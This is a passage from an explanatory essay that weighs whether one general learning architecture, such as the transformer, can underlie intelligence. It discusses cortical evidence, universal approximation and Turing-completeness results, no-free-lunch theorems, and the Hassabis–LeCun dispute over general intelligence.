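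The step from sensory areas to the whole cortex is much harder to defend. Marcus and colleagues point out that the experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which might share a pattern recogniser that planning and language don't use. The rewired cortex also kept some of its auditory properties, and the growing fibres may have relied on chemical signals that visual and auditory areas share. Marcus and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to route vision to a less similar area, such as the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory.

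Cortical areas also differ physically. Marcus and colleagues report that pyramidal cells, a type of neuron, have up to 23 times as many spines (the small bumps where they receive signals) in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual cortex. The mix of inhibitory neurons also differs, and signals in the motor cortex run mostly from upper to lower layers, while sensory areas have prominent connections in the other direction. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes giant neurons in the fifth layer of the motor cortex whose fibres reach the spinal cord to control muscles. It concludes that the cortex is a highly structured, pre-wired computer, which is almost the opposite of Mountcastle's view.

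Anatomy alone cannot settle which of them is right. Seol describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor with about 3,510 transistors that ran early home computers. Removing certain transistors stopped one video game but not another, which made them look specialised for that game, though they did general work that it happened to need. Even with the full wiring diagram, the methods didn't reveal how the chip works. Seol uses the experiment to argue, from differences between cortical areas, that AI needs structurally different modules. But the experiment also weakens that argument, because it suggests we can't tell just from how similar two areas look whether they do similar computations.

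The case for one procedure is even weaker outside the neocortex. Mountcastle said that circuits are similar within a major brain structure but differ between structures, and people need the hippocampus to form memories and the basal ganglia to select actions. *Long-term potentiation*, a review of 50 years of research on how connections between neurons strengthen, reports that this strengthening seems to serve different kinds of learning in different circuits of the hippocampus. At one set of connections it appears to support memory for events without any reward, and at another it may support learning from rewards. So even if circuits shared a rule for changing connections, what they learned would still depend heavily on their design.

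The brain offers some support for the third premise in perception, where a similar learning system seems to handle more than one sense. A realist who wants one architecture for planning, memory and action as well needs other evidence, and the most tempting is the success of transformers.

### From success back to realism

Many people reason in the opposite direction, from transformers to realism. They observe that one design works for text, images, speech and proteins, and infer that these tasks must draw on a common capacity. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists reason similarly, taking the steady improvement of larger models across diverse tasks as a sign that the models are converging on a universal algorithm.

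How much such a success supports realism depends on how surprising it would be if pluralism were true. Bayes' rule, which, as Griffiths (2024), in an encyclopaedia entry called *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, puts it, indicates how rational agents should update their beliefs in light of data, makes this exact:

odds on realism after the success = odds before × (chance of the success if realism is true ÷ chance of the success if pluralism is true)

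Suppose someone starts out giving each view a probability of 50%. The table shows what they should believe after learning that transformers work well across many domains, for four invented pairs of chances.

| Chance of success if realism is true | Chance of success if pluralism is true | Probability of realism afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
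| 50% | 60% | 45% |

Pluralists have good reasons to put the chance fairly high. Training can fill the same architecture with different computations for different tasks. Transformers' success may also come from pattern matching on huge datasets. Seol adds that engineers first convert images and sounds into token-like units, so the reuse of transformers shows that AI designs have converged, not that language, vision and hearing need the same internal structure.

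Realism may also make the success of a particular design less likely than it seems. It predicts that the design will work everywhere only if the second and third premises hold, and both are doubtful. Before 2017, engineers commonly used convolutional networks for images and recurrent ones for text. If a realist would have explained this by saying that nobody had found the right design yet, they cannot treat the later success of transformers as strong evidence for realism, because their view never made it very likely that any given design would succeed.

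One design's success is also weaker evidence for realism if researchers tried many designs. Suppose that any one design has a 40% chance of working across many domains if realism is true and a 10% chance if pluralism is true. If researchers tried a single design and it worked, the probability of realism would rise from 50% to 80%. If they tried ten designs, whose successes are independent, the chance that at least one works would be 99% under realism and 65% under pluralism. Learning only that some design worked would then raise the probability of realism to 60%. People notice the transformer because it spread, so their situation is closer to the second case than the first.

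This argument may also count the same evidence twice. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), the success of deep learning has made neuroscientists more inclined to see the neocortex as a general-purpose learner and less inclined to see the brain as a set of specialised modules. AI researchers, in turn, have cited the neocortex as a reason to look for a general-purpose algorithm. *Thinking Required* (2015), for example, cites Mountcastle's columns and the rewired ferrets. If neuroscientists believe in a uniform cortex partly because neural networks work, their belief is not independent evidence about why neural networks work.

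### Sutton's bitter lesson

An engineer can favour general methods without taking a position on what intelligence is. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods that use growing computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. On his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that relies on more search or more learning overtakes the program.

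Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that detected edges and other features researchers had specified.

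The argument depends on computation becoming cheaper. Suppose expert knowledge makes a specialised program as good as a general one with eight times the computation. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the general program will reach that level on the same budget after six years. But the specialised program can also use the cheaper computation, so the general one overtakes it only if built-in knowledge stops helping or gets in the way. Sutton says this happened in his four cases. It may not happen where data is scarce or computation stays expensive, and because all four cases are successes for general methods, they can't show how often specialised knowledge stayed useful.

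A pluralist could accept all of this. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. That view is closer to pluralism than to the search for one elegant theory of thought. He wants to keep only the method that discovers this complexity simple.

The lesson also falls short of supporting a single architecture. Sutton's general methods are search and learning, and either one can produce narrow systems. He counts Deep Blue as a success even though it played only chess, on special hardware. He also counts modern vision networks, although their convolutions build in an assumption about images. The lesson is a reason to distrust detailed human knowledge in a design, and transformers fit it well because they assume little. But it doesn't set a limit on how much structure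 is acceptable, and a laboratory could follow it while using several architectures.

### The case for separate models

Pluralists usually model one mental ability at a time. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Griffiths, Chater and Tenenbaum's textbook *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2024) for the idea of eventually combining such models into a whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists separate models of how people learn concepts, learn words, infer causes and predict the future. For each model, researchers specify the hypotheses a person might consider and how plausible each is before the person sees the evidence. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the person should conclude, and compare the result with what people do.

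A simplified model of word learning shows the appeal. A child hears a new word for a Dalmatian and wonders whether it means "Dalmatian" or "dog". Suppose the child knows of 40 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and initially gives "dog" a probability of 75%. A randomly chosen example has a 1 in 10 chance of being this particular animal if the word means "Dalmatian", and a 1 in 40 chance if it means "dog". After one example, the probability of "Dalmatian" rises from 25% to 57%. After three examples, all Dalmatians, it is about 96%, because three random dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians.

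The model learns from three examples because its designer gave it the right hypotheses. A general network that starts without them may need far more data. Researchers can also inspect the model's reasoning. If real children still thought the word meant "dog" after seeing three Dalmatians, researchers could check whether the initial probabilities were wrong or whether children don't assume that the examples are random. For scientists who want to explain how people learn words, this is more useful than a high score on a language benchmark. Specialised parts can also offer guarantees. One system that Oldenburg and colleagues cite combines a language model with a logic prover, which takes only valid steps, so any mistake must come from how the problem was translated into logic.

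The programme's main weakness is that someone has to choose the abilities and supply the hypotheses. Marcus and colleagues want a catalogue of the brain's distinct computations, but they call their own list a preliminary guess. The models also have built-in assumptions about objects and other agents, which Sutton warned against. Building in such assumptions helps in a narrow problem with little data, but it becomes harder as the problem expands to include everything people talk about.

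Built-in knowledge doesn't have to be in the architecture, either. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), researchers first trained a neural network to have the priors of a Bayesian model, then had it learn language. The network could learn from a few examples, as standard Bayesian models can, and from complex natural text, as standard neural networks can, though neither standard kind of model could do both. A pluralist could therefore get much of the benefit of a specialised model by training a general architecture differently.

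Pluralist models are also not entirely separate from one another. The publisher of Griffiths, Chater and Tenenbaum's textbook advertises "a unifying theoretical perspective on how the mind works", since models with very different contents use the same rule of inference. A realist could accept this as one abstract process with many implementations. The system with the logic prover also uses a language model, so even a researcher who wants a separate model for each ability may have a practical reason to use a transformer.

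## What universal approximation does and does not show

Oldenburg and colleagues put universal approximators among the designs that realists favour. The theorems behind the name are about which functions a family of networks could compute if someone chose the weights perfectly, which is narrower than the ability to do anything that the name suggests.

### The theorem and the bumps

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between the input and the output. Such a network takes a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1 and computes

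G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(yⱼ·x + θⱼ), summed over N hidden units

Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights yⱼ, adds the products and a constant θⱼ, and passes the result through σ, which can be any continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very large ones. The output G(x) is the sum of the N units' results, each multiplied by a weight αⱼ. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f of these inputs and every error ε greater than zero, there is a choice of N, weights and constants for which G(x) is within ε of f(x) for every x.

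In the universal approximation theorem, the function and the permitted error are fixed first, and the network is chosen to suit them. The family of networks can approximate every function the theorem covers, though no single network can, because the theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. The popular version, as in the title of the *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, leaves out that the function must be continuous, that the inputs must stay within a bounded region, and that the match is only approximate.

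In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar theorem in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), in which σ may jump, as long as it rises from 0 to 1 without falling. Their networks can also approximate functions with jumps, if one accepts large errors on a set of inputs that rarely occurs. Twenty years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that networks without a hidden layer can represent only a narrow class of functions. Nobody knew whether the newer networks had a similar limit, and the theorem showed that they did not.

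With one input, a unit whose weight is large acts almost like a switch. Its output is near 0 below some threshold and near 1 above it. Subtracting a switch that turns on at 0.4 from one that turns on at 0.3 gives a bump that is 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and 0 elsewhere. If every interval has a bump like this, multiplied by the value of f at the interval's left end, the sum is a staircase that follows f. *Foundations of Deep Learning* bounds the error by showing that if the slope of f never exceeds L and each step is ε/L wide, f changes by at most L × ε/L = ε within a step. A function with a slope of at most 1 therefore needs ten bumps for an error of 0.1.

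With two inputs, a bump in the first makes a long ridge across the square, and a bump in the second makes another ridge at right angles. Their sum is 2 where they cross, 1 along the rest of each ridge and 0 everywhere else, so a unit in a second hidden layer that switches on at 1.5 is active only where they cross. With ten inputs, the sum reaches 10 only inside one small cube, which a threshold of 9.5 isolates. Cybenko proved that one hidden layer is enough. He supposed that such networks could not get close to some continuous function and derived a contradiction, which proves that a good network exists without constructing it.

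### What the bumps cost

The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If f changes by no more than the largest change in any one input, cubes 0.1 wide give an error of at most 0.1.

| Number of inputs | Bumps for an error of 0.1 | For 0.05 | For 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 10 trillion | 10²⁰ |

Halving the error doubles the number of bumps when there is one input and multiplies it by 1,024 when there are ten. The original transformer represents each token with 512 numbers. With that many inputs, an error of 0.1 would require 10⁵¹² bumps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

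Cleverer constructions can't avoid this in the worst case, because a function that is merely continuous can take nearly unrelated values in distant cubes, and the network has to store them all. Cybenko stressed that he had proved only existence, and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

But many functions are much easier to approximate than the worst case. A network can approximate the average of ten numbers with a single hidden unit, by keeping the unit's input in the middle range where a smooth σ is nearly straight. In the early 1990s Andrew Barron showed that, for a class of sufficiently smooth functions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N however many inputs there are. The practical question is therefore which functions a design can represent with a small network, which the theorem doesn't address.

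### The version for transformers

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that the transformer is a universal approximator. This means that for any continuous function from n vectors of d numbers to n such vectors, on a bounded region, some transformer comes as close as desired. The result isn't obvious, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token, and tokens interact only through comparisons between pairs. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size 1 and a feed-forward network with four hidden units.

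The proof assumes a fixed sequence length n, an unlimited number of layers, and layers without the rescaling step that real transformers use. Closeness means a small average error, so the error can still be large in a tiny part of the region. The model also needs learned position vectors, since attention alone ignores word order.

Feed-forward layers first round every input number to a grid. Attention layers then give each token a code that depends on the whole sequence, so "I" gets different codes in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". More feed-forward layers then turn each code into the required output. Yun and colleagues first do this with simplified components, such as attention that puts all its weight on the highest score, and then show that ordinary softmax layers can approximate them.

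The second step is the surprising one, and it can be shown with a sequence of two tokens, (0.2, 0.5), where each token is a number on a grid with steps of 0.1. An attention layer can pick out the token with a particular value and raise it by ten times the gap between the largest and smallest tokens. The gap is 0.3, so 0.2 becomes 3.2. A later layer picks out 0.5. The gap is now 2.7, so 0.5 becomes 27.5. A last layer adds 1,000 times the largest number to both tokens, which gives final values, or codes, of 27,503.2 and 27,527.5. If the sequence had been (0.2, 0.6), the first token would have become 36,604.2. The other token can therefore be identified from the code for 0.2, and every pair of different tokens has its own codes.

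In effect, the proof builds a lookup table with an entry for every cell of the grid. For n tokens of d numbers each and a grid step of δ, the number of layers grows like n × (1/δ)^(dn). Ten tokens of two numbers each, with a grid step of 0.1, already give 10²⁰ cells. Yun and colleagues show that no construction can do substantially better for arbitrary continuous functions, so the networks the theorem describes are too large to build or train.

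### Turing machines

Computer science has another sense of "universal", called Turing completeness. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for notes. Such machines can carry out any computation that a program can. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine. Yun and colleagues point out that neither universal approximation nor Turing completeness implies the other.

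People have confused universal approximation with Turing-machine computation from the beginning. After the 1989 theorems, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman wrote that networks with a hidden layer were, put simplistically, "effectively Turing machines". Levelt (1990), in *Are multilayer feedforward networks effectively Turing Machines?*, answered with a toy language of four words: John, Peter, went, and. He numbered all strings of these words from the shortest up. A network should output 1 for a grammatical string and 0 for any other. He weighted the error on the first string by 1/2, on the second by 1/4, and so on. A network that is right about the first 85 strings then has a tiny total error, at most 2⁻⁸⁵. But it may be wrong about string 86, "John and Peter went", and about every longer sentence, while a Turing machine with the rules of the grammar gets them all right.

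Transformers can do better by writing many intermediate tokens for their own later use before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this makes possible and explains how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. The machine's head moves along the tape, reading and writing one cell at a time, and the transformer writes one token per step to record what the head did.

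| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | b | right |
| 3 | 2 | a | left |
| 4 | 1 | ? | ? |

At step 4 the transformer has to determine which symbol is under the head, although it has no tape. It adds up the earlier moves (right, right, left) to find that the head is at cell 1. It then searches for the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, step 2, and reads off the "b". Attention is well suited to this kind of search. The machine's rules then determine the next token.

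The first proof of this kind, by Jorge Pérez and colleagues in 2019, assumed numbers of unlimited precision, which is unrealistic and makes a large difference. With a fixed number of digits, for example, attention can't average over a very long text, because each token's share eventually rounds to zero. Theorists therefore often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length n, which is about 20 bits for a million tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey reports the following results.

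| Intermediate tokens | Precision | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Fixed number of bits | At most what a fixed number of rounds of simple logic can |
| None, or about log n | About log n bits | At most the same with majority votes added |
| Any polynomial in n | About log n bits | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | About log n bits | Everything a Turing machine can |

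The simple logic in the first row can't decide whether more than half of a string's digits are ones. The second row is more powerful but still limits how many steps can depend on one another. A transformer with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of computation before its next token, however long the problem is. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a thousand swaps and asks where a ball ended up. Theorists suspect but haven't proved that no fixed number of rounds is enough for such tasks at every length. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap needs to make only one easy update at a time.

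The third row holds for an idealised attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring tokens. A 2026 proof shows that the last row also holds for softmax attention, which real models use.

Other recent work has reduced the precision further. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) estimates that one earlier proof, which packs the machine's whole tape into the digits of a single number, needs about a million bits for a million cells of tape. The paper's own construction needs a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 5 for a billion steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) needs only a fixed number of bits. It treats the text in the model's context window as a queue. The model reads at the front and writes at the back, so the tape's contents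 circulate through the queue. The model can write an unlimited amount of text, but the window has to grow with the memory that the computation needs. One fixed transformer of this kind could run any program given in its prompt.

In September, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) gave a less favourable result. It proves that rounding errors prevent finite-precision transformers from imitating some machines, including one for arithmetic, on inputs of unlimited length. Even with infinite precision, a change to one token has less and less effect as the sequence grows. The paper finds no such limit for agents that combine a finite-precision transformer with separate modules for memory, decisions and execution. Both papers can be right about finite precision only because they set up the model differently. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that small choices of this sort can change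 the result considerably, which is a good reason not to rely on the unqualified claim that transformers are Turing complete.

### Representing and learning

A design is useful for a task only if some setting of its weights does the task, training finds such a setting, training needs no more data than people can collect, and the trained network still works on inputs it hasn't seen. The theorems above concern only the first condition. In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky (2021) similarly splits a network's error on new data into approximation, optimisation and generalisation.

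A solution can exist without any practical way to find it. Hornik and colleagues' theorem covers networks whose units are either fully on or fully off, but Cybenko noted that people seldom used such units because there were no good algorithms for training them. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so gradient descent gets no information about which way to adjust the weight. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* gives an extreme case, in which a transformer with a limited chain of thought could imitate certain machines, but random training has zero probability of producing it. This doesn't rule out coming close, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5 but is often near it. But coming close may not be enough when there is no limit on input length.

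A lookup table shows that the first two properties are of little use without the others. A table for adding two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and with the right entries it never makes a mistake. The same table could hold the answers for multiplication or any other rule, so it is universal for inputs of this size. Training it is trivial, because it only requires copying each example into its place. But after 10,000 different examples the table is still 99% empty, and it has no entry for 412 + 345 unless that sum was among them. A child who learns to add column by column needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and can then add numbers of any length.

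Neural networks can behave like the table. Hornik and colleagues proved that n hidden units are enough to reproduce any n examples exactly. The theorem doesn't cover what the network does between the examples. Real networks often give sensible outputs there, which must be due to the data, the training method or the architecture's built-in biases. Hornik and colleagues wrote that failures in applications must come from "inadequate learning", too few hidden units or a target that the input doesn't determine. The first two make up most of the problem of choosing between architectures.

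### Why universality cannot explain the choice of transformers

The multilayer perceptron was known to be a universal approximator almost 30 years before the transformer existed. For texts of any fixed length, some network with one hidden layer gives nearly the same output as the best transformer, so engineers who wanted only universality had no reason to switch. Polynomials are also universal approximators on a bounded region, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but engineers don't build chatbots from them. Turing completeness doesn't distinguish the transformer from its predecessors either, because a 1992 proof showed that recurrent networks with unlimited precision have it too.

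Yun and colleagues' proof would work with any component that gives each token a code for its whole context, not just attention. They also trained a 12-layer transformer and replaced some of its attention layers with convolutions, which use only nearby tokens. Replacing the first one or two layers improved results on language tasks and replacing more made them worse, so performance evidently depended on something the theorem doesn't measure.

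Two families of networks can both be universal and yet need enormously different sizes to compute the same function. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1, built from units that output zero for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged. Two such units can make a tent, a line that rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Feeding the tent's output into another tent gives two peaks, a third tent gives four, and ten in a row give a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces from 20 units. With one hidden layer, each unit can add only one corner, so the same zigzag takes at least 1,023 units. The lecture slides *Approximation Theory* present a more general result, Telgarsky's 2015 theorem that some small deep networks compute functions that no small shallow network can even approximate.

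The transformer has a comparable advantage when the order of the tokens doesn't matter. Yun and colleagues' construction needs fewer weights by a factor of n!, the number of possible orderings of n tokens, because it stores one answer for all of them. Such an advantage could help explain why people chose one design over another, but it comes from the design suiting the task. It disappears when the order matters in an arbitrary way, so it isn't a benefit of universality.

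### A preference for simple programs

A realist can reply that universality is only a minimum requirement. An architecture can't learn a solution it can't represent, and this requirement has ruled out some candidates, such as Minsky and Papert's networks without a hidden layer. It may also explain part of the value of chain of thought, since a transformer that must answer immediately probably can't represent some long calculations. But the requirement is too easy to help choose between architectures, because nearly every design now under consideration meets it. It is also too strict, because a system could do everything people care about without being able to represent most continuous functions, which are too irregular to be useful. The more important requirement is that a network of practical size can represent the useful functions.

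The realist can do better by combining a universal family with a preference for simple programs, as AIXI does. Suppose a learner considers every possible table for the addition problem, along with a program for column addition that is 1,000 bits long. The program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while the tables equally share a total weight of almost 1. A sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,999 possible values, so each new example rules out all but about one in 1,999 of the remaining tables, but never rules out the program. After 92 examples, the remaining tables have a combined weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁹, so the program is several hundred times more probable than all of them together. From then on, the learner adds almost all pairs correctly, though it has seen fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible sums.

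This learner succeeds on new inputs with very little data, which universality alone never provides. If many useful tasks have short programs, one learner that prefers short programs could master all of them, which is close to what a realist hopes for. But the example assumes that the learner can search through all the programs, which no real system can do. The learner's success also comes from its preference for short programs, which isn't part of any theorem about what transformers can express. If training gives transformers a similar preference, it could do the same for another universal family trained in a similar way, so the realist would still need a separate reason to prefer the transformer.

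## Whether one learning method can suit many domains

A preference for short programs helps a learner only if short programs describe its data. If every possible pattern were equally likely, no preference would help. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved formal versions of this claim, known as no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s, and people often cite them as a reason to design a separate learner for each kind of problem.

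### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. These three features determine whether a bowl is tasty. A learner has tasted six kinds and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Logically, the results for the first six don't restrict the results for the other two, so there are four possible answers. The table shows the share of wrong predictions for three learners.

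| True labels of the two untasted bowls | Learner predicts tasty, tasty | Learner predicts not, not | Learner predicts tasty, not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty, tasty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tasty, not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Not, tasty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not, not | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The remaining possible prediction, "not, tasty", also averages 0.5, so a learner that studied the six bowls carefully does no better on average than one that tossed a coin. This holds whatever the six labels were, so the average over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds is also 0.5. The theorem extends this to any finite number of cases, so every learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong when averaged over all possible labellings.

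Engineers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert's theorem implies that keeping the worst would work just as well on average across all possible problems.

However, the average gives all four answers equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. Suppose all six were tasty, and someone therefore gives a 70% chance to "tasty, tasty" and 10% to each of the other answers. Predicting "tasty, tasty" now has an expected error of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for "not, not". Critics of the theorem have usually replied that the real world isn't uniformly random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this concedes too much, because Wolpert never justified the equal weights. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011)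 proves that giving more weight to simple labellings is enough to make some learners better than others. Unfortunately, the learners with the best guarantees are computable only in the limit, much like the approximations of AIXI.

A weaker version of the theorem, which needs no averaging, is that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. The other learner can ignore the data and always give the labelling that happens to be right for that problem. So no learner is best at everything, and every learner needs an inductive bias. But the theorem leaves open whether anyone will ever meet the problems on which a particular learner fails.

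Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that the theorems apply only to complete procedures for getting from data to conclusions. Many standard methods are incomplete because someone has to supply both the data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses suited to the problem. Gradient descent, for example, needs an architecture, so the theorems don't count against using it in every domain.

### Real data are simpler than random data

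Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one learner can suit many domains because real problems share a kind of simplicity that random ones lack. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. Random data almost never have a short description. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in 500 when k is 10.

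They use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, a classifier can do noticeably better than guessing only if its description is long enough to store a good part of the answers. On this account, learning fails on random data because the data can't be compressed.

Real labels differ from random ones, which can be shown by compressing them with a trained network. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 yes-or-no labels, which take 100,000 bits to write down. If a network gives the right label a probability of 90% each time, a suitable code needs about 0.15 bits per label, or 15,200 bits in total. If the network itself takes 20,000 bits to describe, the total rises to 35,200 bits. The chance of compressing random labels this far is at most 2⁻⁶⁴⁷⁹⁹. Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels this way, using multilayer perceptrons on tables of data and convolutional networks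 on two standard image collections. The labels shrank substantially for both image collections and for most of the tables.

That rules out random labels, but it doesn't yet show that one learner can suit many domains. Photographs and flight records could both be compressible but in unrelated ways, and each would then need its own learner. In a more relevant experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which are designed for data where neighbouring pixels are related, on tables that have no such structure. They turned each row of a table into a small image with one pixel per column. The networks still predicted well on tasks that included predicting flight delays and clicks on advertisements.

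To find out why, Goldblum and colleagues used a guarantee that depends on how far one can compress the trained network. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the network's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. For instance, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on a million examples has an error on new data at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error, with 99% confidence. In the experiment, the guarantee accounted for most of the networks' performance. A preference for simple functions was evidently enough for useful predictions, even in a design with the wrong assumptions about its input. A design meant for tables might still have done better, and this experiment didn't compare the two.

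Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions had a stronger preference for simple sequences. Although GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced repetitive sequences like 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones, and training strengthened this tendency.

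So some of the preference comes from the architecture, before any training. But not every neural network has it. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), which also examined networks with random weights, it depends on components such as layer normalisation (the rescaling step in a transformer), connections that add a layer's input to its output, and units that replace negative numbers with zero. The original transformer has all three, but other designs can have them too. The preference can help explain why transformers work in many domains, but not why they would work better than their rivals, since convolutional networks also showed it.

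Goldblum and colleagues also have a broader idea of "one learner" than most people who favour a unified architecture, because they count a whole procedure for selecting among models as a single learner. They calculate that an engineer could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, and the chosen model's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. They also combined a small convolutional network, which did better on small image collections, with a vision transformer, which did better on a large one. A penalty made the combination rely on the convolutional network unless the transformer fit the data better, and the combination did well on both the small collections and the large one. A pluralist could accept a single learner of this kind, since it can contain a specialist for each occasion.

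They also say that transformers are limited because a network with a fixed number of layers can't execute many short programs that take a long time to run. Data can therefore be simple, in the sense that a short program can produce it, and still be hard for a transformer.

### Hassabis and LeCun on general intelligence

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether a general learner is possible. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, dismissed the concept on a podcast. He said people think of themselves as general, but "it's simply an illusion". As an example, he said humans are terrible at chess compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

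Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he said that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as approximate Turing machines.

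Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much here, because a system that can run any program may still fail to find the right one from limited examples. Assuming "enough data" also removes the difficulty in the no-free-lunch theorem, which is predicting unseen cases, since someone who has tasted all eight kinds of oatmeal has nothing left to predict.

His better argument in the same exchange was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 even though evolution shaped their brains for hunting and gathering. This is evidence that the problems people meet share enough structure that a learner adapted to some of them can make progress on many others. LeCun's chess example doesn't refute this, because people can learn chess, along with thousands of other things, even though computers play it better.

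### The case for specialists

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny having confused the two kinds of intelligence and say that humans have neither. They doubt it is obvious that brains are approximately Turing complete, but argue that even if brains are, limited memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On this view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

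One argument against general AI is based on the no-free-lunch theorem, restated in terms of energy. A system that spends a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share then approaches zero. The argument's conclusion is that any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task is infeasible.

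It is reasonable to conclude from the no-free-lunch theorem that no single learning method suits literally every task, but few people want a system that does. The theorem gives no reason to prefer specialists for the tasks people do want done. Every learner performs equally well when averaged over all possible labellings, so a specialist is no better than a generalist by that measure. A specialist does better only on problems that suit its bias, and the theorem allows one bias to suit proteins, English and photographs.

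The energy argument is separate from the theorem, and it assumes that work on one task doesn't help with another. Suppose ten tasks each take 82 units of training, but 80 of those units go into learning something common to all ten. Ten specialists would need 820 units, while one system that learns the common part once would need 100. If the tasks have nothing in common, the generalist loses this advantage, and if they interfere with each other, it may do worse than the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and they also cite cases where it hurts, which researchers call negative transfer. How much real tasks share has to be determined by experiment.

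Goldfeder and colleagues offer other evidence for specialisation. Organisms that tolerate many habitats rarely have the ideal traits for any one of them. Planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so an agent that handles only some environments can avoid the hardest problems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, succeeded with a design and training aimed at that one task. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry could match a specialist at either task, unless it developed specialised parts inside.

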